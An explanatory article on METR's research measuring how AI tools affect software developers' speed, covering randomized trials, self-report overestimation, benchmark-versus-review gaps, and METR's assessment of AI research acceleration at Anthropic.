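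The trial also mostly tested one way of using AI, with a developer working alongside a single assistant. Cursor typically generated no more than a few thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). Developers could instead have had several agents attempt the same issue and used another model to pick the best result. Denicola thought it was more promising to run agents on many issues at once. Becker and colleagues also had preliminary evidence that autonomous agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of the same projects. The agents usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a maintainer would still have had work to do.

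METR's researchers considered leading with the finding that developers overestimate AI's benefit, according to the organization's post on how it communicates research (METR, 2025). They thought this finding was statistically stronger than the slowdown and more likely to hold elsewhere. They put the slowdown in the main chart's title anyway, because they were confident they had measured it correctly and did not want their own belief in fast AI progress to affect what they reported. Rush also considered the overestimation a key result, and argued that it did not depend on which AI tool the developers used.

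## Repeating the trial with newer tools, and what it means for measuring AI progress

If skilled developers can believe that AI saves them time while it slows them down, an AI company that asks its own staff how much faster they work may get a badly wrong answer. METR raised this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR published this review as an organization,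 and Rush's own comments about overestimation were about the developers in the trial.

Both the economists and the machine-learning experts wrongly predicted a large speedup. Averaging forecasts cancels out errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. The two groups had probably seen many of the same studies and benchmark scores, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

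Benchmark scores can mislead too. METR's time horizons were rising quickly in early 2025, which meant AI could complete longer and longer tasks, yet AI slowed developers down in the trial. Both results can be true because agents in a time-horizon test work alone and are usually scored automatically, while developers in the trial had to produce changes that a reviewer would accept. METR also had agents attempt tasks from the trial. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the agents' code often passed the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

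Suppose a maintainer needs 50 minutes to write the core of a change and another 50 for tests, documentation and tidying up. With an agent, the maintainer spends 20 minutes prompting and waiting, then 45 reading and repairing the core. The agent left out the tests, documentation and tidying up, so those still take 50 minutes. The issue now takes 115 minutes instead of 100, even though the agent's version of the core would have passed an automatic test.

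In 2026, Rush, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and Becker studied this gap again by asking four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes, as The Decoder reports. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. METR (2026) does not treat this as a fundamental limit on what AI can do, because the agents could not respond to the reviewers' comments as a human developer would. The newest agents in the study dated from the second half of 2025.

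### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial with the same basic design in August 2025 to see how AI's effect was changing. Rush co-wrote the report, which METR published in February 2026. By then, many more open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 issues in 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the early-2025 trial. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of what it had paid before.

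| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late-2025 trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late-2025 trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By the late-2025 estimate for returning developers, an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 82 with it, but the interval runs from 62 minutes to 109, so the result doesn't prove an 18% gain. The estimate comes from only ten people. The much larger group of new developers had a far smaller speedup, and its interval also includes no change. The shift from +19% to −18% in completion time doesn't follow the same sixteen people, because six of them are missing from the second figure.

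### How missing tasks shrink the speedup

METR's bigger worry was that developers were keeping the most suitable work for AI out of the trial. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has five issues, each of which would take 100 minutes without AI:

| Issue | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Subtle bug in old code | 105 |
| Small feature | 100 |
| Change to a setting | 95 |
| New set of tests | 60 |
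| Repetitive rewrite | 40 |

Across all five, AI cuts the total time by 20%, from 500 minutes to 400. If the developer doesn't submit the rewrite, because doing it by hand would be miserable, AI cuts the time for the remaining four by only 10%, from 400 minutes to 360. If the developer also holds back the tests, the other three take 300 minutes with or without AI, and the speedup disappears. Random assignment can't fix this, because it only makes the comparison fair for the issues that developers submit.

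Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some issues because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers wouldn't join a study that made them do half their work without AI. Some who did join were less likely to finish an issue if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those issues.

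These developers were acting on what they expected AI to do, and the early-2025 trial had shown that such expectations can be far too high. But AI did better in that trial on the issues where developers expected the most help, so it is reasonable to think the missing issues would have shown a larger speedup, even if smaller than the developers expected.

The lower pay probably made the problem worse. An AI enthusiast might accept $150 an hour to work without AI half the time but turn down $50. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason developers stayed away, but it changed the pay at the same time, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

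Agents also made time harder to record. Suppose a developer working on an issue spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent runs for another 40 minutes while the developer does something else. The issue took 10 minutes of the developer's attention but 50 minutes from start to finish. Some developers told METR they found it hard to say how long such issues had taken. Others said the quality of their finished work, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI.

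METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the speedup. Based mostly on what participants had said, it also thought developers were probably benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Other ways to measure the effect

METR listed six approaches it might use next. Each has its own weakness:

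| Approach | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people may accept working without AI | A few unusual days may not resemble normal work, and higher pay adds to the cost |
| Records of ordinary work | Large amounts of realistic data | People choose when to use AI, so the comparison may be unfair |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and able to cover many kinds of work | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
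| Fixed tasks | Developers can't withhold the tasks that suit AI | The tasks may not resemble the developers' own work |
| Tests of agents working alone | Easy to repeat, with no need for anyone to give up AI | A good score doesn't show how much time a person saves |
| Assigning AI to developers instead of issues | Less selection of individual tasks | AI enthusiasts are more likely to refuse, and the effect is harder to detect |

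METR had already used transcripts of Claude Code sessions to estimate how much AI sped up its own staff. In a study that METR (2026) published in February, Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 transcripts from seven technical employees. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work without AI, and Deng divided this estimate by the time the employees had spent. On this measure, AI made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the work they did with Claude Code.

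Deng thinks the real gain was substantially lower. The model tended to estimate longer times than people did, and the transcripts left out work done without AI. They also included tasks that people would otherwise have skipped. For one employee, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI in a sample of eight pull requests. The employee with the largest saving usually ran more than two agents at once. Deng suggests that METR's trials may understate AI's benefit because developers worked on one issue at a time, and that future trials should allow parallel work.

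METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked separately how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was three times for speed, but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

AI can speed up someone's work much more than it increases the work's value. For example, someone might spend four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours, so AI made this person 3.9 times as fast. But if the website was just a nice extra, it added little to the value of the week's work.

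Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have estimated more accurately because they knew about the early-2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of emailed invitations got a response, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

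### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026, METR was trying to measure more directly how much AI was speeding up AI research and development. From August to October, it studied this at Anthropic. METR staff reviewed internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but notes that it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

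The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. They roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but they had no randomized comparison to support this estimate. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

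In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. In the assessment, METR regarded these self-reports as very loose evidence, a caution that the early-2025 trial supports. Even if the employees were right, it would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence.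 That may be true, but readers have to rely on METR's account of the redacted evidence.

The answer affects safety decisions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

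METR's capability update, published two weeks later by Kinniment and colleagues, also found rapid improvement, but weaker results on tasks that needed judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its employees considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by automatically checking its answers, but they have no equally quick way to check whether a new research direction is worth pursuing. Rush did not contribute to the update.

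### From faster coding to faster progress

Even an accurate measure of how AI changes the time an issue takes would not show how much more a company produces. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this at 718 firms, using records of code, project tasks and meetings from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet.

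After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and asked for revisions more often. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in the number of completed tasks or projects. For agents, they could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no evidence that each task had become larger, which could have hidden an increase in output.

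The study covers far more people than METR's trials, but the firms chose when to adopt AI. If firms adopted it just as their work was about to speed up or slow down for other reasons, the estimates would be wrong. The comparison also measures the effect of adoption on a whole firm, including employees who rarely used the tools.

AI can double coding speed while saving a much smaller share of a project's total time. If a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code, halving the coding time cuts the total to 80 hours. If the extra code then adds 10 hours of review, the total is 90 hours, a saving of 10%. In AI research, the team may also have to wait 100 hours for a model to train. The total then falls from 200 hours to 190, a saving of 5%.

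AI can also speed up research in ways this calculation leaves out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Choosing better experiments could matter more than the hours saved on any one experiment.

This makes it hard to interpret the amount of code that AI companies produce. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase would still mean that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the argument's assumptions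 and conclusion.

In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Rush and Tom Cunningham looked at research output more directly. They examined public records of new discoveries for changes in the rate of discovery, especially after January 2026, whether or not anyone had credited AI.

The clearest increase was in software vulnerabilities. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematical discoveries had probably accelerated too, though Cunningham and Rush found them harder to count. But they found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware.

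That last result is surprising given METR's later findings at Anthropic, because making algorithms more efficient is one of the main ways to improve AI. Cunningham and Rush suggest that AI companies may be finding such improvements and keeping them secret. People may also be spending much more on AI to find vulnerabilities than to improve algorithms, or today's models may be better at finding vulnerabilities.
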